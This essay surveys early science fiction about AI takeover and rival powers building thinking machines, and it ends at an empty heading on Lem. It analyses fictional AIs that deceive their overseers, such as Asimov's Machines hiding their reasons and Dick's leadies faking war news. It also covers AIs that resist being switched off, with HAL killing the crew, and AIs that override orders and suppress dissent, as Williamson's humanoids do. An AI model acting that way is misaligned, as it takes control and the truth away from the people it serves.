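# Science fiction as an early source of scenarios for AI takeover and superpower competition

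## What did stories of machine takeover look like before the electronic computer?

Stories in which machines outgrow and rule their makers go back at least to 1863, about eighty years before the first electronic computer and a century before most technical writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Writers later imagined rival powers building such machines to use against each other. Researchers, officials and AI companies now debate both possibilities seriously, and people still cite the old stories in these debates, sometimes as early warnings and sometimes as a reason to dismiss the worry. Which scenarios of takeover and rivalry appeared first in fiction, and what happened to them once they could be compared with real machines?

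An AI takeover means that one or more machines gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. This includes a machine that everybody obeys gladly but could no longer stop, and excludes a robot that kills its inventor before someone switches it off. Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A takeover does not require it, and in several of the early stories people lose control to machines that are not especially clever. An AI race is a contest in which rivals build ever stronger AI because each fears that the other will do so first. The early writers used none of these terms. The machines they knew were steam engines and factory machinery, and they disagreed mostly about how machines would take over.

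### Butler's machines and the Erewhonian ban

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's newly published *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius.

Butler begins with how quickly machines had developed, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. He argues that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people copy and improve the designs that serve them and let the others die out. Engineers meanwhile keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects that power to become for machines what intellect is for humans. If this continues long enough, man will be to the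 machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

The machines that succeed humans in Butler's 1863 letter feel no greed, jealousy or ambition. They treat people kindly, as a farmer treats cattle, because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. They take over without a battle, as more people each day spend their lives tending or developing machines because they see it as in their interest. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, which reprints the letter, calls these successors hostile, but the letter's text does not support that.

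Butler calls for war only at the end, when he says that every machine should be destroyed, without exception. He argues that anyone who calls this impossible concedes that people have already made something they lack the power to destroy. On this account, the takeover happens when people depend on machines too much to switch them off, regardless of any goals the machines may have.

Butler developed the idea further in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a hidden country where advanced machinery is illegal. Three chapters give the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to ban it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve, describes Butler's argument that reproduction can be collective. This answered an obvious objection to his letter, that no steam engine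 has ever given birth to another. Some flowers cannot breed without bees, and most ants in a colony never breed at all. In the same way, one set of machines can produce another, with people as the go-betweens. According to the treatise, people put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it profits them. Butler also feared that machines would level out the differences in men's strength, so that selection would stop favouring the strong and the human body would dwindle to a remnant.

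"The Book of the Machines", a treatise within Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, expresses no fear of existing machines, but warns that they are quickly turning into something else and asks whether it would be safer to forbid further progress while people still can. The Erewhonians fight a civil war over the question and, after haggling over the cutoff, destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

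Some of this is plainly a joke, including the 271 years and the letter's talk of "a fertile union between two steam engines". Butler also argued the other side. In "Lucubratio Ebria", a letter to *The Press* of July 1865 whose title means roughly "a drunken night's work", he described machines as extra limbs with which people extend their bodies and speed up their own evolution. A rival philosopher in *Erewhon* defends the same view. Some reviewers took the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin, which Butler denied in the preface to the next edition. He was probably trying out an analogy to see how far it would go, and enjoyed how far it went. His writing is therefore weak evidence for any prediction, but the argument about dependence doesn't rely on whether he meant it. The mathematician Alan Turing had that argument in mind when he cited *Erewhon* in 1951.

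The ban reappears in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). Herbert sets the book many thousands of years in the future, in an empire whose ancestors rose against thinking machines in the "Butlerian Jihad". A religious commandment still forbids anyone to build a machine that imitates a human mind, so specially trained people do the calculating instead. Pessimists Archive repeats the common belief that Butler's letter inspired the Jihad but cites no statement by Herbert, so the name remains the main evidence. Herbert also changed the danger from machines to the people who have them. One of his characters explains that people let machines think for them in the hope of freedom, but other people with machines then enslaved them.

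In both books the ban on machines holds partly because no outside rival threatens it. Erewhon is cut off behind mountains, and one commandment binds the whole of Herbert's empire. Neither book therefore had to address what a country should do if it gives up its machines and its neighbour does not.

### Comfort with no way out

The English novelist E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and his only science fiction story, "The Machine Stops" (1909), starts roughly where Butler's letter ends. Everyone lives alone in a small underground room. A single worldwide Machine supplies food, medicine, music and conversation, so people exchange ideas all day and hardly move, and their bodies have grown feeble. A young man, Kuno, briefly reaches the surface, and afterwards his mother, Vashti, wants nothing to do with him.

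The Machine has a "mending apparatus" that repairs all its other parts, but this apparatus begins to fail. The first faults are small, such as defects in the music, but later the air and light fail too. The inhabitants cannot repair the Machine or survive outside it, so they die when it stops.

The plot does not require the Machine to think. Glenn (2022), in *Radium Age AI*, a survey of artificial minds in early science fiction, remarks that it is unclear who programs the Machine. Forster seems to have intended this, since no living person in the story understands the whole Machine. Whether this counts as a takeover depends on how broadly one defines "control". The Machine has no aims of its own, but people have lost the power to decide how they live, and by the time they notice, they cannot recover it.

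Twenty years later, the British writer S. Fowler Wright imagined machines that keep working perfectly and make people unnecessary. His story "Automata", printed in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929, has three episodes. In the first, a scientist tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over humanity's privileges. By the second, machines are everywhere and hardly anyone has children. In the third, one of the last humans has the job of drawing a picture, which still requires imagination, and is sentenced to death for not finishing it properly.

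In the passages that Glenn reprints, machines displace people for ordinary reasons, factory workers through economic pressure and domestic servants through fashion. Some people rebel and lose, partly because other people fight on the side of the machines. By the end the machines service themselves and, as Taylor and Dorin note, design their own offspring. Butler's machines were kind to humans because they needed human help to reproduce, but Wright's machines do not need that help and are not kind. The only escape Wright allows is a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery and the means of rebuilding it. The book chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* compares this with Butler's remedy.

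### Workers that revolt

Writers who preferred an open revolt usually had it grow out of labour relations. In Adeline Knapp's "The Discontented Machine" (1894), another of the stories in Glenn, a cutting and stamping machine in a shoe factory becomes conscious and asks for wages. Its owner answers that the market is full of machines willing to do the work. The machine has little bargaining power because it is so easily replaced, and it loses the dispute.

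The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) in 1920, and it premiered in 1921. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. In the play, a factory mass-produces robots from artificial living matter rather than metal. They have a human shape but no feelings, and they cannot reproduce. The factory sells them as a cheaper and more productive substitute for human workers. Robots also do most of the work in the factory itself, where humans hold only the senior posts.

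The disaster in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* results from several decisions, most of them made for a reason. Employers replace their workers with robots. When the workers riot, people arm the robots against them, and governments then use robots as soldiers and fight more wars. Human births collapse, and nobody quite knows why. One of the factory's scientists experiments with robots that feel pain and irritation, and the robots come to despise their masters. They kill everyone outside the factory and surround it. The people inside think they can still bargain with Rossum's written formula for the living matter, without which the robots will wear out and disappear, but Helena, the general manager's wife, has already burned the papers.

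Čapek also touches on national rivalry. Domin, the general manager, wants to stop making universal robots and open a factory in every country. Each factory would make robots of its own colour and language, and people would encourage them to hate the robots from every other factory. Of the works from this period discussed here, Čapek's play comes closest to depicting rival nations with rival thinking machines. But Domin wants the hatred to keep robots from uniting against people, and he never gets to try his plan.

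Later, under siege, the company's business manager refuses to blame anybody in the room. He argues that demand, not management, sets the output, and that the whole world wanted robots. Taylor and Dorin observe that Čapek is the only writer they reviewed who engages much with the idea that people might control how the machines reproduce. In his play, the company keeps the means of that control locked in a safe throughout but continues to fill orders.

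Two lesser-known stories begin with politics or war. In Michael Williams's "The Mind Machine" (1919), a revolutionary circle attempts a coup, using living machines to try to seize a planetary power company from within. The machines rebel against the revolutionaries too, occupy the cities, and leave people to live in caves for many years. In Guy Dent's *Emperor of the If* (1926), men could not face poison gas, so they built gas-proof machines to fight from. A war to abolish the gas then used so much of it that civilians had to move into machines as well. Another war was fought to end that one, and during it the machinery showed its first signs of revolt. Dent treats this as comedy, but he also suggests that people may accept dependence on machines because an enemy gives them little choice, a possibility that Forster and Wright leave out.

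### Machines that build better machines

In most of these stories people still design the machines, so people set the pace of improvement. *The Last Evolution* (1932), by John W. Campbell, an American who later became an influential science fiction editor, removes that limit. In its twenty-sixth century, machines think and act for themselves and live peacefully with the two million remaining humans, most of whom spend their time on games. The few humans who still do science work as the machines' partners. The machines reach the right answer by steady logic, while the humans guess at it without knowing how they do so.

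Invaders from another star then attack with a ray that kills all living things but leaves machines unharmed. To find a defence, the machines pool their knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 uses a half-formed idea about the hydrogen atom from the human scientist Roal to build F-2, which is smaller and has a far greater source of energy and unlimited memory. The work burns out F-1's generators. F-2 decides not to repair them because "my type is better", and breaks F-1 down for material.

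The defence comes too late to save humanity. The rays sterilise the Earth, and only two men survive, under a shield. F-2 builds a huge power plant to create a mind of pure force. It tries but fails to read the first such mind's thoughts. The new mind declares that beings of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone, then fires on F-2. F-2 dodges and destroys it with a stronger beam from the power plant. A second attempt succeeds, and that mind drives the invaders away without destroying them.

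Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently the second time. The failed attempt takes up only a few paragraphs, but it reveals a problem that the friendly partnership between men and machines had hidden. F-2 could not predict what a more capable mind would do, and it survived because it still had the bigger weapon. The machines in the story inherit humanity's place rather than seize it. Aliens do the killing, the machines fight to prevent it, and Roal, one of the last two men, considers the outcome an improvement.

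Three years later, Campbell described the process of improvement outright in "The Machine", published in *Astounding Stories* under the pen name Don A. Stuart. On Dwranl, a planet of the star Sirius, a people much like humans build several thinking machines and set them to work on scientific problems, including the obvious one of how to make a better thinking machine. The machine with that task can think without a break and forgets nothing worth keeping. It advances slowly at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly".

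Campbell's account is an early description, perhaps the first clear one, of what later writers call recursive self-improvement. Designing a thinking machine takes thought, so a machine that applies its designs to itself also becomes a better designer, and it improves faster the more advanced it already is. Butler had written of improvements accumulating without limit, but through human labour, and Wright's machines designed their offspring. Campbell described a single machine improving itself and said that the rate would climb. That acceleration depends on an assumption he took for granted, that each gain speeds up the search for further improvements by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Thirty years later, the mathematician I. J. Good named the runaway form of this process the "intelligence explosion".

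In Campbell's story, the harm comes from people's dependence on the Machine rather than from the improvement itself. The people of Dwranl tell the Machine to make life better for them, and it takes over government and industry. Over many generations they forget how to do anything for themselves and come to worship it. The Machine concludes that its help is hurting them, leaves, and in the 1950s arrives on Earth, where the same thing happens. When it leaves Earth early in the twenty-second century, the food dispensers and air cars stop everywhere at once. Most people turn to savagery. Those who survive are mainly hobbyists who had taken up farming and old engines to pass the time. People get their future back only because the Machine returns it, and they could not have forced it to.

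### The plots in stock by 1940, and the missing one

By 1940, fiction had covered human dependence on machines, machine revolt, bans on machines and machines that improve themselves, mostly in separate stories. It had also depicted machines that govern. In Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), a philosopher proposes, around 1950, that a giant computer should run human affairs. A brotherhood forms to build the Brain, which then assigns the world's work until a wandering star hits the planet fifty million years later. Glenn notes that any thought against it counts as a mental aberration. In Laurence Manning's *The Man Who Awoke* (1933), another Brain looks after everybody from birth to death in the year 10,000.

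Each of these brains rules the world without a competitor. No story from before 1940 in Glenn or in Taylor and Dorin has two enemy governments that each use a thinking machine to plan their wars, though Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and may have missed one. Čapek's robot soldiers are infantry. Dent's gas-proof machines serve as armour long before they show any will of their own. Campbell comes closest, since one of the machines that F-2 builds is a "coordinator" that directs the defence of the Earth, but the investigators who search the invaders' ships find hardly any machine with even slight intelligence. The story therefore lacks an AI race, which would need two such coordinators and two governments afraid of each other.

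## How can a machine take over by doing what it was told?

In the 1940s, American magazine writers described how people might lose control without any machine rebelling. Somebody gives the machines a well-meant instruction, the machines carry it out thoroughly, and people end up with no say in their own lives. John W. Campbell, who had written "The Machine", was by then editing *Astounding Science Fiction* and published two of the best-known examples.

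### The humanoids' Prime Directive

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, begins with a failing business. Underhill sells androids, which are clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers. Within days, a rival showroom appears where small black robots called humanoids do all the selling. Its sign gives their Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls all the humanoids.

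The humanoids take over the town by making offers to its residents. Every household gets a free trial. Business owners may sign over their property in exchange for service, and when Underhill refuses, a humanoid tells him softly that he has no choice. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid tells him he no longer needs to work. The humanoids place a large deposit with Underhill's bank, which then stops lending to him. The humanoid invites him to consult his attorney, but lawyers in the capital are already going out of business.

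The humanoids' prohibitions start when Underhill, upset, runs a stop light. A humanoid helping the police has no interest in punishing him. It explains that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings", so every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

The humanoids' reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts the premise. "Guard men from harm" sets no acceptable level of risk. Almost everything people do carries some risk, and a humanoid can do nearly all of it more safely, so any activity left to people is a danger the humanoids have failed to remove. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a later reissue, describes the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

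People become miserable when they lose their work and pastimes. The humanoids regard happiness as part of what they protect, so they must treat the misery too, but they cannot give back activities they consider dangerous. Instead, they operate on the brains of those who resist, which leaves no unhappy person as evidence against the method. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay that compares Williamson's robots with Isaac Asimov's, notes that the surgery removes even the memory of rebellion.

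Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to a war that ruined Wing IV, and in his grief he designed robots that nobody could turn into weapons. To ensure this, he put their central brain beyond human interference, so the humanoids stop even him from repealing the Prime Directive. After decades on the run, he builds a device in Underhill's garage apartment to destroy the brain from a distance, but it fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of his former life. After seeing this, Underhill hurriedly assures them that he is happy too.

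Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. In a 1991 interview he connected it with the atomic bomb and the fear that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. He also saw his early childhood in it. His family lived on a remote ranch in Mexico, and his mother, frightened of what might happen to him there, kept him in a crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them. Underhill similarly finds it hard to fight the humanoids because they never wish him harm.

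### Asimov's Laws

The rules that govern Asimov's robots resemble the Prime Directive, but they come in an order of priority. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, first set them out explicitly as the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as far as the First and Second Laws allow.

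Asimov's Laws are a device for making plots. They prevent a robot from turning on its maker, so the trouble in his stories comes from gaps in the rules and conflicts between them. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy is expensive, so his builders have given him an unusually strong sense of self-preservation. He retreats when he gets too close to the danger at the pool, then turns back to follow the order once he is further away, so he runs in circles. One of the engineers breaks the loop by putting himself in danger, because the First Law outranks the other two and will make Speedy rescue him. Many of the stories are about how the Laws go wrong, though people sometimes cite them as a proposal for controlling real robots.

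Asimov's First Law already contains the humanoids' problem. It forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, and it outranks obedience, so a robot that took it strictly would have to stop people from driving even if they ordered it not to. Asimov noticed this in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where robots keep rushing to pull scientists away from brief, harmless doses of radiation until the scientists have some robots built without the clause about inaction.

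### The Machines that run the economy

In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) extended the Laws from single robots to the government of the world. The last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052. Four giant computers called the Machines plan the economy, one for each Region of the Earth, and unemployment, famine and war have disappeared. Engineers developed the Machines in ten steps, using each artificial brain to do the calculations for a more complicated one, and no human can now check the result.

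Then small things go wrong. World Steel overproduces by twenty thousand tons, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind, a Spanish mercury mine underproduces, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Deseret News (2026), in a magazine piece that opens with this story, describes the Machines as starting to glitch, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, sees it that way at first.

Byerley goes through the possible causes. The director of research insists that the Machines cannot malfunction. Feeding them false data is nearly impossible, because they reject any figure that does not fit with their other data. Byerley concludes that somebody must be ignoring the Machines' instructions. He finds that people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, whose powerful members resent taking orders from the Machines. He decides that they are trying to discredit the Machines,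 and plans to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who appears throughout the book, tells him he is wrong. She argues that disobedience cannot throw the Machines off because they treat it as data. If a manager always produces more steel than his Machine advises, the Machine can advise less, and he will produce the right amount. She concludes that if the results are bad, the Machines must have caused them deliberately.

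Calvin's explanation depends on a change in the First Law. She says that because the Machines work for everybody rather than for any single person, the Law becomes "No Machine may harm humanity", whether by action or inaction. She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity most and that destroying the Machines is the most likely cause of future disruption, so their first duty is to preserve themselves. Since the Society's members threaten them, the Machines arrange for those members to lose influence, with as little injury as possible. One member's iodine plant fails because a Machine lets a more efficient competitor open in the same city without warning him, and he takes a lesser job with the competitor. Another member, the canal's engineer, resigns after a cave-in. The Machine's figures show that he miscalculated, but he swears that it gave him different figures the first time, which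 is probably true if Calvin is right.

Self-preservation, the lowest of the Three Laws, has thus become the Machines' most urgent task, though nobody has rewritten the Laws. The Laws also lead the Machines to keep secrets. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to account for the steel figures, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that an explanation exists, but that the Machine withholds it because it would hurt people's pride and the Machines must not make people unhappy.

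The Machines may no longer be obeying the First Law as Asimov first wrote it. That Law protects each human being, including the man who lost his plant. Once "humanity" replaces "a human being", the Machines can weigh one person's loss against many people's gain. Williamson's humanoids likewise allow themselves to injure someone to prevent a greater injury to another. Calvin admits that she is guessing, and nothing in the story confirms her account.

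Asimov nevertheless gives Susan Calvin the last word. When Byerley says "How horrible!", she replies "Perhaps how wonderful!" Byerley himself gives the reason early in the story, when he describes centuries of wars over dynasties, religion, colonies and ideology, which people thought inevitable and which force never settled. With atomic weapons, humanity might not survive another round. The Machines make such conflicts avoidable, or "evitable". Googe (2017), in a thesis on Asimov, reads this confidence as deliberate. Googe argues that even after the Second World War, Asimov believed technology could help humanity and prevent conflict, and that he wrote against his culture's doubts about it.

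Calvin also argues that humanity never controlled its future, because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided it. This argument is weaker than she thinks. A drought does not target the people who are building reservoirs, whereas the Machines quietly ruin their opponents' careers, and Calvin says that no one can stop them. This is an AI takeover even if everything she hopes for comes true. She even allows that the Machines may be steering humanity towards a simple farming life or a rigid caste society, and that they would prefer not to tell anyone.

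### HAL's conflicting orders

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew. People often explain its behaviour with reasons that appear in Clarke's novel of the same name but not in the film.

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a ship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Bowman and Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the astronauts find nothing wrong. They shut themselves in a small pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It then kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes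 HAL's modules. A recorded message then reveals the true purpose of the voyage. Viewers never learn for certain why HAL acted as it did, and a simple malfunction would explain most of what they see.

In Clarke's novel, HAL turns on the crew because its purpose conflicts with its orders. It exists to pass on information accurately, but the mission's planners have ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. HAL has to deceive them as long as they are alive, and their deaths would remove the need to lie. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control works this out and calls the result an "incompatible conflict". The scene does not appear in the finished film.

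The threat of disconnection makes matters much worse. HAL has been ordered to complete the mission and regards itself as necessary to it. HAL cannot do that if it is switched off, so anyone who means to switch it off becomes an obstacle. HAL does not need to hate the astronauts for this to follow, as Rojas points out, or to value its own life. In Clarke's novel, HAL has never been unconscious and thinks of disconnection as death, but its reasoning about the mission would lead to the same killings without that fear.

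HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was originally much closer to Asimov's robots. In an early draft it was a robot called Socrates, whose designer tells it, as a demonstration, to turn off the oxygen supply of two hibernating men. Socrates refuses, citing the First Law. HAL has no such rule, and it kills the sleeping crew. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher who advised on the film, later used stories of this kind in his own warnings.

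People have very different chances to object in the three stories:

| Story | Instruction | What the machine infers | How people lose control | Could anyone have objected in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | Every risk is a harm to prevent, and so is unhappiness | Humanoids take over work, property and driving, and operate on those who resist | Sledge could have, before he started the humanoids; later objectors face surgery |
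| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Do not injure a human being or let one come to harm | Humanity needs the Machines, so their opponents must lose influence | The Machines steer the economy, and society with it, in secret | Hardly, because the Machines hide what they are doing and allow for disobedience in advance |
| *2001* (1968, with the novel's explanation) | Report accurately, hide the purpose of the voyage, complete the mission | With the crew dead, the orders no longer conflict and nobody can switch HAL off | HAL kills four of the five astronauts and locks out the last | Yes: the planners could have dropped the secrecy, and Bowman does disconnect HAL |

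HAL's revolt is not an AI takeover, since it affects one ship and a man with a few tools ends it.

### Did the machines take their orders too literally?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later introduced the term perverse instantiation for cases in which a machine fulfils the literal wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate. In one example, people ask a superintelligence to make them happy, and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Rojas gives the everyday example of a passenger who asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible, without adding that the driver must not run anyone over. A human driver knows this without being told, but a machine may not. Perverse instantiation is one form of misalignment, the broader term for any mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

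The surgery on discontented people in Williamson's story is close to Bostrom's example and appeared more than sixty years before it. But literal reading does not fully explain the humanoids' behavior. Their directive also includes the word "obey", yet they stop obeying whenever an order involves danger. They rank protecting people above obeying them, although the directive's wording does not set that priority. Part of the disaster was also what Sledge had asked for, because he wanted robots that people could not redirect.

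The term fits Asimov's Machines less well. They follow what they take to be the purpose of the First Law rather than its wording, and the story's leading expert on robots approves of the outcome. For a reader who finds the ending alarming, the danger is that machines may interpret their instructions too freely.

As Rojas says, HAL's problem is that its orders conflict, not that one of them is unclear. Killing the crew is a perverse way to satisfy the orders to tell the truth and to keep the secret, because it leaves HAL with no one to deceive or inform. Clearer wording of either order would not have helped, since somebody had to notice that they clashed. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is a better example than HAL, because it obeys an order to keep the peace by ruling everyone.

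### Machine rule as an improvement

Many writers and readers disliked the assumption that powerful machines must be a threat. Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories*, the first science fiction magazine, in 1926, thought the genre should promote science as a cure for human suffering. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) describes an editorial he wrote in 1931, when many people blamed machines for the unemployment of the Depression. In it he scolded writers "who should know better" for treating machines as a Frankenstein monster that humanity must finally destroy. He was defending machines, not government by machines. Asimov defended machine government too, which went against the trend, since Hipple finds the AI fiction of the 1950s and 1960s generally pessimistic.

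The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the central idea of Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable for thinking about the future. From 1987, the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation run by superintelligent Minds. Its human citizens mostly like the arrangement. Unlike the citizens in Asimov's story, they know who is in charge. They are also free to leave.

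There is a serious case for rule by such machines. Human governments start wars, and a machine that reliably prevented nuclear war could make many other mistakes before people were worse off under it. But it would be hard for anyone to discover that the machine was wrong about something important. Asimov's Machines hide their reasons to spare people's feelings, and Williamson's humanoids cut out the memory of dissent. Most people in both worlds would say they were content, but that is poor evidence that the machines are serving them well. Campbell's Machine at least left when it concluded that its help was hurting people. The humanoids cannot leave, because that would expose people to harm.

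Asimov also makes machine rule easier to accept by setting the story in a world without international rivalry. When it appeared in 1950, the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs. In the story's 2052, North America and the former Soviet Union are both in the Northern Region, and all the Regions belong to a single federation. Each Region has its own Machine, but the four Machines use one another's results, and no Region uses its Machine to plan a war against another.

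## When did fiction begin to show rival powers racing to build thinking machines?

Asimov left international rivalry out of his imagined 2052, but other writers of the late 1940s and 1950s built their stories around it. At first they described only parts of a race. In one story a single country builds a brain to run its defence, and in others a weapon improves itself until nobody can control it. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem combined these parts in 1959, in a speech in a detective novel.

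### Why anyone would automate a war

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. By the mid-1950s both had hydrogen bombs, the largest of which were hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The American arsenal peaked at more than 30,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at around 40,000 in the 1980s.

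Warning times shrank as the arsenals grew. In the early 1950s a bomber needed hours to fly over the Arctic between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which could make the trip in about half an hour. Radar might detect it fifteen minutes before it landed, and a missile from a submarine near the coast left even less time. In those minutes a government had to decide whether the attack was real and how to respond.

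In 1958 the US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence network that eventually had about two dozen centres, each with some 250 tons of computing equipment. The computers collected radar reports over telephone lines, tracked every aircraft and worked out courses for fighters to intercept intruders. They could also steer some fighters through the autopilot. Officers still decided which aircraft were hostile and whether to shoot. SAGE could not defend against missiles, but it showed that a machine could take over the parts of a battle that were too fast and complicated for a human staff.

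In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a different reason to automate. His "doomsday machine" was a computer wired to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs and programmed to set them all off if another country attacked. Kahn did not want the United States to build one. The machine needs no intelligence, because it deters an enemy only if nobody can stop it. In most of the stories, governments turn to machines because people think too slowly or too badly to win a war. Several of these stories are older than both SAGE and the intercontinental missile, so they were guesses about where the atomic bomb would lead.

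### One brain in a mountain

In *The Brain*, the German writer Heinrich Hauser (1948) imagined the United States building a giant thinking machine in response to the atom bomb. *Amazing Stories* printed the novel under the pen name Alexander Blade. It opens in 1960, when the machine is already running.

The machine's inventor, the brain surgeon Howard Scriven, had written to the President that human minds would fail in an atomic war, because even generals in a deep shelter would suffer shock and make mistakes. He proposed a mechanical brain that felt no shock, "augmenting and controlling the work of a general staff". The government has spent three billion dollars on it and hidden it inside a mountain, and even Scriven does not know which one. It has the capacity of 25,000 first-class human brains and can work on two thousand problems at a time.

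The army, the navy and half a dozen departments now keep bringing the Brain their problems. Scriven considers this a waste. He wants the Brain to compare human and insect societies and design a more stable civilisation, and he wants people to "abide by the laws which The Brain lays down". Semper Lee, a termite expert Scriven has recruited, objects that nobody should use a machine to force people to be happy, but he joins because the government calls it his duty.

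The Brain examines Lee's memories with rays, and two doctors tell him that it cannot risk even an unconscious grudge against technology among its associates. He and the other new staff then swear to serve it with undivided loyalty. Months later, after midnight, it speaks to him through a piece of test equipment and says, "I think, therefore I am." The next night it orders him to come back every night and complains that human speech consists of "animal noises". Soon it asks him how many gods there are and what kind of power plant they run on.

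When the Brain wakes, it already has a secret location, a huge budget and a staff chosen for loyalty to it. The government took these precautions against foreign enemies, but they would also protect the Brain from anyone at home who wanted to switch it off. Scriven argues for building it because of the enemy's bombs, and his argument would hold even if the enemy had no thinking machine, so the novel shows only one side of a race.

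### Two war computers, and weapons that evolve

Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952) imagines a third world war, fought in 1972, in which both superpowers let strategic computers called EMSIACs direct the fighting. Martine, an American army surgeon, deserts and spends eighteen years on a remote island. When he returns, he finds that the survivors have tried to cure themselves of war by having their arms and legs amputated. They replace them with artificial limbs that work better than the originals, and the two blocs compete for the rare metal the limbs require. War breaks out again, this time without the computers. Wolfe was more interested in why people wanted machines to command them than in how the machines came to power, so the computer war is mostly over before his story begins.

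Philip K. Dick published two stories in 1953 about machines that fight a war between the Soviet Union and the West, with opposite results. In "Second Variety", a Soviet attack has ruined North America and United Nations (UN) troops are close to defeat when their side releases the "claws", small bladed robots that hunt anything alive. UN soldiers wear radiation tabs that keep the claws away. Underground factories build and repair the claws without human supervision.

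The factories begin to design new models, including robots that look human. One is a wounded soldier who begs for help and another is a small boy with a teddy bear, and both get into bunkers because the men inside feel sorry for them. Major Hendricks, a UN officer who has come to talk to the Soviets, learns of another variety that no one has identified. He trusts a young woman named Tasso and tells her how to reach the UN's secret base on the Moon. After she leaves in the only rocket, he sees a crowd of identical Tassos walking towards him. Tasso had used a bomb designed to destroy other robots, and Hendricks takes some comfort in his last thought, that the machines have already begun an arms race of their own.

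In "The Defenders", everyone has lived underground for eight years, believing that robots called leadies are fighting an atomic war on the poisoned surface. When a few Americans go up, they find green fields and undamaged cities. The leadies on both sides stopped fighting as soon as the people were out of the way. They have been using model cities to fake news of destruction, and they plan to look after the real cities until people get over their hatred. They seal the way down so that the Americans cannot tell anyone. A Soviet party is also stranded on the surface, and the two groups begin to cooperate.

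The leadies' deception prevents a catastrophe, and Dick clearly approves of it. While it lasts, it also meets the definition of an AI takeover, because whole nations live underground and have no way to discover that the information they receive is false. The two sides' machines can cooperate because they share an interest that their governments do not recognise. D. F. Jones turned this idea into a threat in *Colossus*.

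The Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov wrote about a self-improving weapon in "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor named Cookling takes a small mechanical crab and piles of metal to a deserted island. The crab eats metal and builds copies of itself, which do the same. Cookling wants to drop such crabs on an enemy to eat its tanks and guns. The copies differ slightly, and he expects the crabs to fight over each other's bodies once the metal runs out, so that the best design survives. They do fight and grow larger, and when no other metal is left, one kills Cookling for the metal in his teeth.

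Dneprov's crabs have no strategy, and Cookling's enemy never appears. Dneprov made the builders Westerners, whereas Dick, an American, made his own side responsible for the claws. The weapons in both stories improve by variation and selection, as Butler had feared machines would, but they do so in a few days or years and without people choosing the better designs. Their makers want this. A weapon that improves without waiting for its designers would give them an advantage over any enemy whose weapons do not, but nobody would have seen its next version in advance.

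### Lem's speech about the two brains

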